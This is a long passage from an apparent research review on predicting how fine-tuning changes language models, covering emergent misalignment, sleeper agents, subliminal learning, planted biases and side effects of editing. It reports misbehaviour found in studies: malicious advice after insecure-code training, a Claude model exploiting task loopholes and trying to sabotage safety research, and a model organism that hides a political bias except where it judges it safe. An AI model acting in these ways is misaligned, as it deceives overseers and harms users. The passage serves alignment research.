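Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no. Training improved both, although the large model still answered no too often. On new claims from CHIVE, including some from simulated tests of misconduct, the trained models did about as well as Opus did using the transcript.

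The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it forecast Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Training the models to explain their behavior helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

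Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found little sign of self-knowledge in models without such training. In nine evaluations, they measured how often 12 models showed behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and compared these rates with several kinds of forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
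| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better forecasts than asking it about AI agents in general, and it biased the answers in the model's favor. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

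Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models' forecasts about themselves improved, but the training changed the behavior they were forecasting. If a model starts to behave more like other models, a forecast based on general knowledge of AI will fit it better, even if the model has learned nothing about itself. They therefore calculated

self-specific gain = gain in the model's own forecasts − gain in forecasts from other models' behavior

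On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for a Llama model's own forecasts rose by 0.218. The correlation for forecasts based only on other models' behavior rose by 0.126. So more than half of the apparent gain came from Llama behaving more like other models, and the remaining 0.092 was specific to its own forecasts. For a Gemma model, 0.289 of the 0.408 gain was specific to its own forecasts. These gains didn't carry over consistently to other evaluations.

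Karvonen and colleagues took the correct answers from each model's behavior before training, so more typical behavior afterwards can't explain the gains from CHIVE. But a model that scores well may be predicting how it behaved before training rather than how it behaves now. They also trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. Its behavior hardly changed, and its forecasts were no more accurate than those of the version trained without the penalty.

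A model's forecasts of its own behavior can keep up when that behavior shifts. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a cue in the prompt, using a similar penalty. Its behavior still drifted a little. Where the old and new behavior called for different forecasts, the model's forecast matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments of people's conduct and 63% for refusals, although all its training examples described the old behavior. Without the penalty, its behavior drifted further and its forecasts fitted the old behavior better. When Guo and colleagues added other training to change the model's behavior deliberately, its forecasts followed the change without any new examples.

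## What researchers expected of further training, and what happened

Researchers have seldom written down what they expected further training to do to a model. The clearest recorded forecasts come from a survey about emergent misalignment and a study of AI agents that ask needless questions. In other cases, one can only infer what researchers expected from a method's purpose or from how surprised they said they were. That is weaker evidence, since people easily misremember what they would have predicted.

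### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise came from a team led by Owain Evans, director of the nonprofit Truthful AI. The team first reported it in 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes it more fully. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention.

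The researchers say they expected further training to teach GPT-4o only to write insecure code. It wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines and that a user tired of their husband hire a hitman. On eight test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

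The researchers then varied the training data to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't make the model broadly malicious, and neither did training it to obey harmful requests, although it did then obey them. In the most informative variation, the insecure code stayed the same but the user asked for it for a benign reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans gives the example of a user who wants to see a vulnerability for a computer security class. With this change, most of the misalignment disappeared, although some can remain on prompts with the right cue.

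Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns from the intent behind the assistant's answers as well as from their content. This makes forecasting harder, because someone who inspected only the answers in the two data sets would make the same forecast for both and be badly wrong about one.

The format of the test also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. It produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on 14,927 of these lists. The resulting model gave the most misaligned answers when the wording of a question resembled the training data.

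These data sets are artificial, but Evans describes later work at Anthropic that came closer to how the company trains its models. A Claude model learned to exploit loopholes in programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Researchers also found some unintended misalignment in models that Anthropic had trained for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones.

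### The survey of experts

Before publishing the 2025 paper, Evans's team asked a group of experts to predict the result, without telling them that the team already had a surprising result. According to Evans, the respondents didn't expect what the team had found. Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it.

Hiding the result from respondents was sensible, because people who know that an experiment produced a surprise will guess something strange. But Evans calls the exercise "a little survey" and doesn't say how many people took part, which outcomes they considered or what probabilities they gave. The survey is good evidence that most respondents didn't predict the result, but without those details nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell whether a few did.

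The survey is weaker evidence about how well experts forecast training in general. Emergent misalignment became famous because it was surprising, and experts might have predicted the results of a less remarkable training run much more accurately. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) nevertheless draw the broad conclusion, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, that researchers don't understand language models well enough to know what fine-tuning will do.

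### Was the result predictable, and how large was it?

The expectation that training will generalize strangely fits almost any strange result, so it is too broad to predict emergent misalignment specifically. Some people think the experts should have seen it coming, including a commenter in one online discussion who said that training was always going to generalize in many crazy ways and that emergent misalignment was just the kind of thing to expect. This view gave no reason to expect a model that behaves like a cartoon villain rather than one with incomprehensible goals, or to expect the problem to go away when users ask for the insecure code. The commenter also concluded that people can barely predict how training will generalize, which agrees with the survey.

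Another critic, Peter Johnson, thinks misalignment spreads like any other concept, in proportion to how closely a model's original training text connects the new examples with the test questions. Bad medical advice is closer to bad relationship advice than insecure code is, so it should spread to relationship questions more easily. That fits a later experiment in which models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for an open-weight model trained on insecure code. But Johnson had already seen these results, so this was an explanation rather than a forecast. A forecast would require a formula that measures closeness before training.

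Johnson also objects to the headline rate because the eight test questions were hand-picked. On a larger set of questions that the team had chosen beforehand, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 5.7% of the time, about the same as the 5.2% for the model trained to obey harmful requests.

The rate also depends on the judge. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer for harm from 0 to 100 and discard incoherent ones. In a student project that used the same method on models fine-tuned on ordinary data, the judge marked some answers as misaligned because they were written as database queries or in the style of a story. The rates fell when the students told the judge what the training data contained and asked it to ignore such formats and styles. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, warns that a single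 rate can also fail to distinguish lost ability from changed behavior. Models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behavior.

None of this explains why the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same eight questions, so the experts were wrong about whether the training would have a broad effect. The size of the effect is less clear, because a forecast of 5% would have been nearly exact on one set of questions and far too low on the other.

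Measurement problems also affect how well a fix appears to work. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an initial finding that a handful of good examples could undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length between the two data sets. After evening out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

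### Training away a concealed political bias

A small experiment on Gemma-3-4B compared two ways of removing a behavior that a model hides from some people. The researchers told the model in a private instruction that it secretly held conservative views, that its developer disapproved of them, and that it should share them only with users who were certainly conservative. They also fine-tuned it on 300 multiple-choice political questions. The model then gave conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal users more than 99% of the time.

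The set-up imitates a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it can get away with it, and a conservative user stands for such an opportunity. The researchers first tried adversarial training, in which they tempted the model into the unwanted behavior and trained it to respond differently. The risk is that the model learns to recognize the traps and continues to misbehave elsewhere.

The expected result didn't occur. After training on 16 examples with openly conservative users, the model gave liberal answers to other openly conservative users about 76% of the time. The researchers also tried less obvious traps, using invented people who liked guns but might well have been liberal. Training on 16 of these examples raised the share of liberal answers to openly conservative users to 85%, and training on 800 raised it to 99%.

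In the other method, which needs no traps, the researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to 2,400 openly liberal users, as it already did. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows how many percentage points the hidden behavior fell. For the last column, the researchers reversed the roles and made the model secretly liberal.

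| Learning rate | Secretly conservative model | Secretly liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 88.5 (57.7 in a second version) | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | 19.8 | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | 5.0 | not tested |

The second version came from the same procedure with a different random seed, which controls the randomness in training. Changing the seed alone changed the effect by 31 points. Someone forecasting the effect of "more training on good behavior" would need to know the learning rate, and even then could be far off.

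Forecasts based on earlier research would also have been unreliable. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models with hidden behaviors, called sleeper agents, and found that some kept those behaviors through several kinds of further training, including adversarial training. A forecaster who relied on that result would have expected training on liberal users to fail. That forecast would have been nearly right at the lowest learning rate and wrong at the highest. The two results don't contradict each other, though, because the sleeper agents that kept their behaviors through reinforcement learning were much larger than Gemma-3-4B.

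The high learning rate did little apparent damage to the model's other abilities. Its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 57.4% to 53.6% when the researchers installed the bias, but rose slightly during the removal.

It is less clear what adversarial training removed. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so part of the drop in conservative answers may have come from failing to recognize these users, rather than from losing the tendency to give them such answers. The researchers measured recognition by having the model complete a sentence about the user's politics, a method they consider fragile.

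### Why model organisms lose their behavior

This bias may have been easy to remove because it was recent. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests that planted behaviors may be "shallow", since simple probes can detect sleeper agents and ordinary training can make smaller ones forget their hidden behavior.

A likely reason is that a few hundred examples change the weights only slightly. Further training on something else changes them again, and nothing in the new data rewards the model for keeping the planted behavior, so the behavior can fade even if the new data is unrelated to it. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Redwood Research describes unpublished experiments in which merely changing the kind of safety data used in further training quickly removed hidden behaviors. Those models were small, so the result may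 not apply to larger ones.

Fixes can be fragile for the same reason, because training out a bad behavior with a small data set also makes a slight, recent change to the weights. This fits He and colleagues' finding that cheating often came back when they trained their repaired models further.

A developer who judges remedies by how well they work on model organisms would thus probably overestimate how well they work on a behavior that developed over long training. Redwood Research proposes testing remedies on behaviors of that kind, even harmless or useful ones. For example, researchers could take a model that already cheats on some tasks, train it on a varying number of corrected examples, and measure how much less it cheats on other tasks. They could also try to make a model reveal dangerous information that it has learned to withhold, without showing it the correct answers. This would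 resemble training a model that is deliberately hiding what it can do.

### How the training recipe changes a model organism

Two model organisms can show the same unwanted behavior equally often but differ in other ways that affect an experiment. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues trained three harmless quirks into a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using up to seven recipes for each. The recipes included imitating conversations that displayed the quirk, training on invented documents about it, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. How easily interpretability tools could find a quirk depended strongly on the recipe.

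Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for the reason in 19 of these models. Many had lost general abilities. Two models showed a cake-baking quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

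The researchers also retrained 80 of the models from *Pando*, the earlier test in which forecasters had to work out hidden decision rules. The original models had learned by imitating one-word answers, and some could no longer explain their decisions. The original models scored 86% as high as the base model on a standard test of conversation. Retraining with DPO largely repaired this damage. The logit lens's ability to reveal the hidden rules improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool can therefore perform poorly in such a test partly because the model is damaged.

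To make model organisms more realistic, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over imitation, and then a step that moves the trained model part of the way back toward the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q to 1 keeps the full effect of the training, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. A value in between recovers some general ability but weakens the planted behavior. The researchers tested this on medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor was again more successful at finding the biases in models that had kept more of their original abilities.

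These studies tested how well tools find a behavior, not how well further training removes it. But a training method that changes how a model stores a behavior could easily affect both. Anyone forecasting whether a remedy will work on a model organism should therefore know how its makers trained it, as well as how often it misbehaves.

### Recorded forecasts about needless questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) contains the most detailed record of forecasts about training. The paper studies AI agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft, although there is only one. Four of the five models did this on more than 80% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did it on about a third.

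They fine-tuned each model on corrected responses in two ways. One changed all the layers of the model. The other, the localized edit, changed only a band of layers around the place where steering could make the model act instead of ask. To pass, an edit had to meet four criteria:

- at least halve the number of times a supervisor, played by a program, had to step in
- cut the supervisor's total burden by at least 50%
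- reduce justified questions by no more than 10 in about 100
- lower a general ability score by no more than 5 points

The burden counted both watching and stepping in:

burden = (tasks watched + 2 × interventions) ÷ all tasks

The two methods had opposite results on the first two models. On Qwen2.5-3B, the localized edit passed, but training all the layers made the model ask too few justified questions. On Gemma-2-2B, training all the layers passed, but after the localized edit the model never asked a question.

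The researchers' explanation was that the direction that controlled asking overlapped with a general direction for response style in Gemma, but barely did in Qwen. They inferred a rule that a localized edit should pass when the overlap is small, and wrote down what it predicted before evaluating each new edited model. After the first failure, they added a second rule based on how deep in the network the decision to ask took place. Under this rule, a localized edit in the middle layers should fail by suppressing justified questions.

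| Model | Forecast for the localized edit | First result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Overlap rule: pass | Failed, because justified questions fell from 94 to 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Both rules: fail | Failed, because justified questions fell by 51 |
| Phi-4 | Overlap rule: pass. Depth rule: fail by suppressing justified questions | Failed, because the burden fell by only 28%, while justified questions fell by 9 |

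For OLMo, the overlap rule also predicted that training all the layers would fail, but this training passed easily. The Phi-4 result was evidence against both rules. The depth rule had correctly predicted a failure, but for the wrong reason, which the researchers could tell only because they had forecast each criterion separately. They had agreed beforehand on when to stop revising their rules, and they didn't try a third rule.

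A much simpler forecast, that localized edits always fail and training all the layers always passes, would have done better. It would have been right in 16 of 18 runs, including two repetitions for each of these three models. But nobody had a reason to make that forecast at the start, when each method had passed on one model and failed on the other.

The researchers also predicted that the first results would hold when they repeated the whole procedure twice, from data collection to evaluation. For four of the six combinations of model and method, the verdict was the same in all three runs. On Mistral-Nemo, training all the layers failed in one of the three runs. On Phi-4, the localized edit cut the burden by 28%, 49.5% and 72%, and passed only in the last run, so any rule that predicts one verdict per model would have been wrong about at least one of these runs.

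Zavattari and colleagues kept these forecasts in their own notes, so readers can't verify that they were made before the results. The tasks were also very simple, and only 5 of 13 candidate models were suitable for the study. Still, researchers seldom publish forecasts that failed this clearly, and these were informed by detailed measurements of the models' internals.

Simpler remedies also had surprising results. Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions in all three runs, from 67 to 80, 65 to 66 and 72 to 82. The number fell to 9, 0 and 2 when researchers steered the model only if its activations indicated that the request was clear and that it was about to ask a question. Some agents also repeated questions that the user had already answered. Including the agent's earlier question in its prompt stopped this completely in the two models tested,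 so training would have been the wrong remedy.

### Side effects of editing and unlearning

Training and direct edits to a model's weights can have side effects, as steering does. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit that looks for them. The audit gives the same prompts to a model before and after an intervention. One language model reads some of the paired answers and describes a difference between them. Another uses that description to judge which version of the model wrote each answer in a new set. The audit keeps only descriptions that reliably help with this task, after allowing for the number of descriptions tested.

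To check the audit, the researchers prompted a model to adopt one of 36 personality traits, and the audit identified the trait in every run. They then applied the audit to three real interventions. The first trained a Llama model on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. The second, knowledge editing, changed ten facts in another Llama model by altering its weights directly. The third, unlearning, was earlier researchers' work training a model to forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of descriptions that passed, and the column headings give the number tested.

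| Intervention | Personality statements (135) | Texts to complete, many about people (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Training on the reasoning examples was extensive, so the many changes it caused are unsurprising. The effects of knowledge editing are more surprising because it is meant to change particular facts and leave the rest alone. The edited model often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new facts had apparently affected unrelated answers. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test based only on yes-or-no answers to personality questions had shown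 almost no change.

Nobody recorded a forecast of these side effects, so "unexpected" here means only that they went beyond the interventions' purpose. The descriptions also need some caution, because each one tends to combine several differences and can help identify the edited model even if parts of it are wrong. Pope and colleagues offer the link to Tirana as an explanation after the fact. They could test it by editing a different set of facts and predicting which topics would appear.

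The side effects of unlearning were milder. The model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong when completing a text about a person or thing, even when the subject was unrelated to Harry Potter. The best description separated the two versions with an AUROC of only 0.644. On the 135 sets of personality statements, the audit found no reliable difference, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

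## Predicting the effect of training before it is run

Zavattari and colleagues inferred their first rule about needless questions from two models, and other researchers might have inferred a different rule from the same results. Several methods published in 2026 replace this kind of judgment with a calculation. Two people who apply the same method to the same model and data get the same forecast, and researchers can test the method on as many training runs as they can carry out.

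### Hidden preferences in training data

Training data can change a model in ways that nobody would guess from reading the data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text never mentions it. For example, researchers tell one model that it loves pandas and have it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then names the panda as its favorite animal more often.

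Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such changes from the data and the untrained model. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the untrained model on the training examples and record its activations at the end of each one.
2. Average these activations over all the examples, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favorite animal is, while adding the averages to its activations.
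4. Count how often the behavior appears in the answers. This rate is the forecast.

The third step is to steer the model, using the average activation as the direction. Steering usually subtracts a second average, but this method doesn't, so the direction reflects the topic and format of the examples. The researchers hypothesize that it also contains a faint trace of the hidden preference, and that adding enough of the direction makes the preference visible.

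The method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would name pandas 23.2% of the time after training on the panda data. The model did so 63.4% of the time, so the forecast had the right direction but was 40 percentage points too low. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o predicted anything, even though GPT-4o was looking for signs of the preference and its instructions explained subliminal learning. But these are weak comparisons, because the researchers had already used keyword searches, language models and human readers to remove any example that seemed related to the preference.

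The results for four preferences in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, were mixed:

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was far too low, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. Across all four, the mean squared error was only 9% lower than that of the null forecast.

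The New York rate also fell, to 0.8%, after training on ordinary data with no hidden preference, so most of the drop probably came from the training itself. The method seems to miss this effect because it simulates only the content of the data. Its forecast doesn't change with the learning rate or the number of passes through the examples. The learning rate alone made a very large difference in the experiment on concealed political bias, so the method can't be expected to predict the size of an effect accurately.

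The forecast depends on the steering strength, which the researchers chose separately for each model and task. They say they used the largest strength at which the model still wrote coherently. For Reagan, with averages from 64 examples, the forecast was 17.4% at a strength of 1, 19.6% at 2 and 10.8% at 3, where the model was starting to write incoherently. None of the reported strengths brought the forecast close to 98.4%.

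Wang and colleagues also tested whether harmless-looking data would make Qwen3-14B less safe. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of prompts designed to provoke them. Training on each of four data sets raised this rate by 1 to 7 percentage points. The method correctly predicted a rise each time, but its mean squared error was 22.5, the same as the null forecast's. It also ranked the data sets badly. The largest rise came from examples of secure code, for which the method had predicted one of the smallest.

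The forecasts took 10% to 27% as long as the training they replaced. As few as four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would grow, though every example in that data set came from a model with the preference. The researchers expect forecasting to be harder with real data sets, which would mix such examples with ordinary ones.

The method needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. It has no coefficients fitted to trained models, so each data set is a fairly new test, except for the choice of strength. The paper tests the method only on behavior that training might introduce, but a developer could apply the same steps to corrective examples and see whether an unwanted behavior becomes rarer.

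### From one subject to another

When a model learns to give bad medical advice, its advice about home repairs may get worse too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found a regular relationship between how often a model misbehaves in the subject it was trained on and how often it does so in other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters either to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with users. Each training set covered one subject, such as medicine, and the tests covered that subject and several others. They varied the training settings so widely that some models hardly learned the behavior and others learned it almost completely.

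The pattern is a straight line once the rates are on a different scale. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, a rate of 84% has a probit of about 1, and a rate of 16% has a probit of about −1. The relation is

probit(rate outside the training subject) = intercept + slope × probit(rate inside it)

The intercept and slope depend on the two subjects. Suppose the training subject is medicine, the intercept is −1 and the slope is 1. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions has a probit of 0 in medicine, so its probit in the other subject is −1, a rate of about 16%. If further training raises the medical rate to about 84%, the probit in medicine rises to 1 and the probit in the other subject rises to 0, a rate of 50%.

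In the paper's main comparison of 14 pairs of subjects, a single line for all five models accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in each pair.

#### Why changing the settings doesn't stop the spread

Common ways to train more gently, and so limit how far a behavior spreads, are to lower the learning rate, stop earlier, penalize large weights, or use low-rank adaptation, which restricts the form that weight changes can take. If all these settings leave the model on the same line, they reduce the spread only by reducing what the model learns inside the training subject. In the example, lowering the outside rate from 50% to 16% also lowers the inside rate from 84% to 50%. In the tests on Qwen2.5-14B, neither the weight penalty nor low-rank adaptation changed the slope by more than 0.13.

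This doesn't matter if the behavior is unwanted everywhere, as unsafe medical advice is, but it does when developers want a behavior in only one context, such as terrible advice from a game character.

Training only the last few layers can get around the restriction because it changes the slope. For a model trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table shows the effect of halving the slope in the invented example while keeping the intercept at −1.

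| Rate inside | Rate outside, slope 1 | Rate outside, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 50% | 31% |
| 98% | 84% | 50% |

A lower slope helps only once the model has learned the behavior well, and at low rates it can make the spread slightly worse. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models that gave unsafe advice equally often inside the training subject. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last three layers instead of the first three typically lowered the rate of unsafe advice outside that subject by only 2 percentage points. The typical reduction was 28 points in the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time inside the subject.

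Nobody knows why the choice of layers matters. One guess is that certain layers hold a general tendency to give unsafe advice, and that training only the last few leaves those layers unchanged. But steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope didn't fall steadily when later layers were steered.

The remedy also failed for excessive agreement. Models were excessively agreeable about as often outside the training subject as inside it, whichever layers the researchers trained. A developer who used the unsafe-advice results to forecast this outcome would have been wrong.

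#### How well the line predicts a new model

The researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, because a line fitted to all five is bound to look better than a forecast for a new model. They scored the predictions so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the fifth model's average, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The median score was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive agreement, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 tests scored below 0. The lowest score was for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, where the outside rate hardly varied.

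The rates depend heavily on the judge, as they do in research on emergent misalignment. Of the same 547,156 answers, 25.4% counted as unsafe under the researchers' own grading instructions and 4.3% under those that Betley and colleagues had used. Each set of rates followed a line, and the slopes were broadly similar, but a line fitted to one judge's rates may not hold for another's.

This method forecasts less than its name suggests, because it needs the rate inside the training subject, which developers can measure only after training. It also needs earlier models trained and tested on the same pair of subjects. Developers still have to train the model, so the method saves them only a test. They need to be able to question the trained model, but don't need access to its activations. The method describes how a behavior spreads as a model learns it, but the experiments don't show whether the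 model would move back down the same line if developers trained the behavior out.

### Forecasting side effects from similar values

Johnson explained emergent misalignment as behavior spreading between subjects that a model already connects closely, but he had no way to measure closeness before training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested five such ways in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They studied good behaviors rather than bad ones because good behaviors can have side effects too. They cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more prone to flattery.

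The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding. They trained four base models toward one value at a time, using two training methods, and looked at how each model's support for the other values changed. The tests were 11,188 invented situations in which two values recommend different actions. If support for a value rose, its score was the share of the possible increase that the training had achieved:

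score = (support after − support before) ÷ (1 − support before)

If support fell, the researchers instead divided the change by the support before training. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, and a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5. The main results cover 49 trained values and the effects of training each one on the other values in the set.

To forecast these effects, the researchers calculated a list of numbers for each value. The more similar the lists for two values were, the more they expected training on one value to increase support for the other. The simplest list came from running a standard program that turns text into numbers on the value's written description. The best list was a steering direction, computed from the model's activations before this training on answers it had written to support or oppose the value.

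The best methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for the written descriptions. Under simple assumptions, a forecaster using the best methods would correctly pick the larger of two possible side effects about 65% of the time. A forecaster using the descriptions would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Similarity could not correlate perfectly with side effects because it is the same in both directions, whereas training on value A can affect value B differently from how training on B affects A. The steering experiments showed the same asymmetry. Liu and colleagues estimate that it limits any similarity-based method to a correlation of about 0.89. The best methods are far below that limit.

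The same study suggests that developers can forecast side effects much better if they already have measurements from a different model. When the researchers used the same training method on two models, the correlation between their side effects was 0.87 to 0.94. Even when the training methods differed, it was 0.58 to 0.69. Some of this agreement may come from values that shift easily under any training, and the models also shared test situations. Still, measuring the side effects once on a small open-weight model would have predicted those on a larger one far better than any of the five similarity measures did. This fits the earlier finding that records of past experiments improve forecasts more than a stronger forecaster does.

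The similarity measure may also help predict whether the effects of training will last. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated those values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values in the next reply. Models returned to their values more often when the values in their set were similar to each other. The correlation was 0.43 when the researchers measured similarity from activations, but only 0.12 when they used the descriptions, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

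The researchers didn't fit the similarity measures to the results they were predicting, so such fitting can't have inflated the accuracy. The best measures need the untrained model's activations but not the training data. Computing the steering directions from the actual training examples instead of the model's own answers improved the forecasts only slightly, and chance could explain the improvement. The measures produce only a ranking, so a developer can't use them to predict how large a side effect will be.

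This method comes closest of those here to forecasting a remedy, since training a model to give honest feedback is one way to reduce flattery. But it predicts the training's side effects on other values rather than how well the training achieves its aim. The researchers also didn't start with models that had a particular unwanted behavior to remove.

### Short trial runs

Two models with the same test scores can respond differently to the same training. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, measure a model's response by briefly training four copies of it, each on 32 examples of a different artificial task, such as summarizing tables or applying rules in sequence. They record how each copy's performance changes in mathematics, code, science, reading and general text.

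These changes are the basis for predicting how the model will respond to training on real problems. One version of the method treats the effect of, say, mathematics training as a mixture of the trial effects:

predicted change = weight₁ × change in trial 1 + … + weight₄ × change in trial 4

The weights come from other model families, for which the researchers have already measured the effect of mathematics training. As a hypothetical example, the effect of mathematics training in those families might match half the effect of trial 1 plus a quarter of the effect of trial 2. If trial 1 raises a new model's reading score by 4 points and trial 2 lowers it by 4, the forecast is 2 − 1, or a rise of 1 point. A second version replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible formula fitted to the same measurements.

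The researchers developed both versions on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models. They then recorded forecasts for two new families, GLM and Granite, before training those models on the real problems. This test is stricter than most in the field. The table gives the typical error on a common scale.

| Forecast | GLM | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Current scores alone | 1.339 | 1.172 |
| Trials, weighted mixture | 0.624 | 0.634 |
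| Trials, flexible formula | 0.712 | 0.544 |

The trials roughly halved the error of forecasting from current scores, but that baseline is easy to beat. In the development experiments, it had an error of 9.987, while using the average change in the other families gave 7.895. The two trial methods did only slightly better than that average, with errors of about 7.77. The evidence from GLM is stronger, because both trial methods had errors well below the 0.939 from averaging over models from other families at the same stage of preparation.

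The trials were less reliable at predicting whether performance would rise or fall. On GLM, the weighted mixture averaged 75% accuracy across rises and falls, where guessing would give 50%. But it mispredicted every clear change from science training, and repeating that training four more times gave the same result. On Granite, its accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 65.4% using current scores alone.

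The trials also didn't clearly help with choosing what to train on next. The researchers had a forecaster pick the most useful of the four kinds of training for various goals. Using both the trials and current scores, it picked the best one 63.6% of the time on Granite and 39.5% on GLM. Using the average from other families, it did so 64.8% and 43.2% of the time. The average had an advantage because it came from models that had gone through the same preparatory training, but this is another case in which a better estimate of the effects didn't lead to a better choice.

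To use the method, researchers must be able to train copies of the model and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answers. The method predicts changes in ability, not whether training will introduce or remove unwanted behavior. It also predicts the effect of training with only 32 examples, whereas a remedy might use thousands.

Researchers can predict more about a full run from a short trial on the actual training data. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements from the first 100 steps of training with simple statistics about the data, such as its size and how repetitive it is. Its forecaster learned from hundreds of training runs with one model, Qwen2.5-7B. On 370 other runs with that model, it predicted the final score on a test of general knowledge with a typical error of 1.47 percentage points. To forecast an unwanted behavior this way, a developer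 would need a similar record of training runs, with that behavior measured before and after each one.
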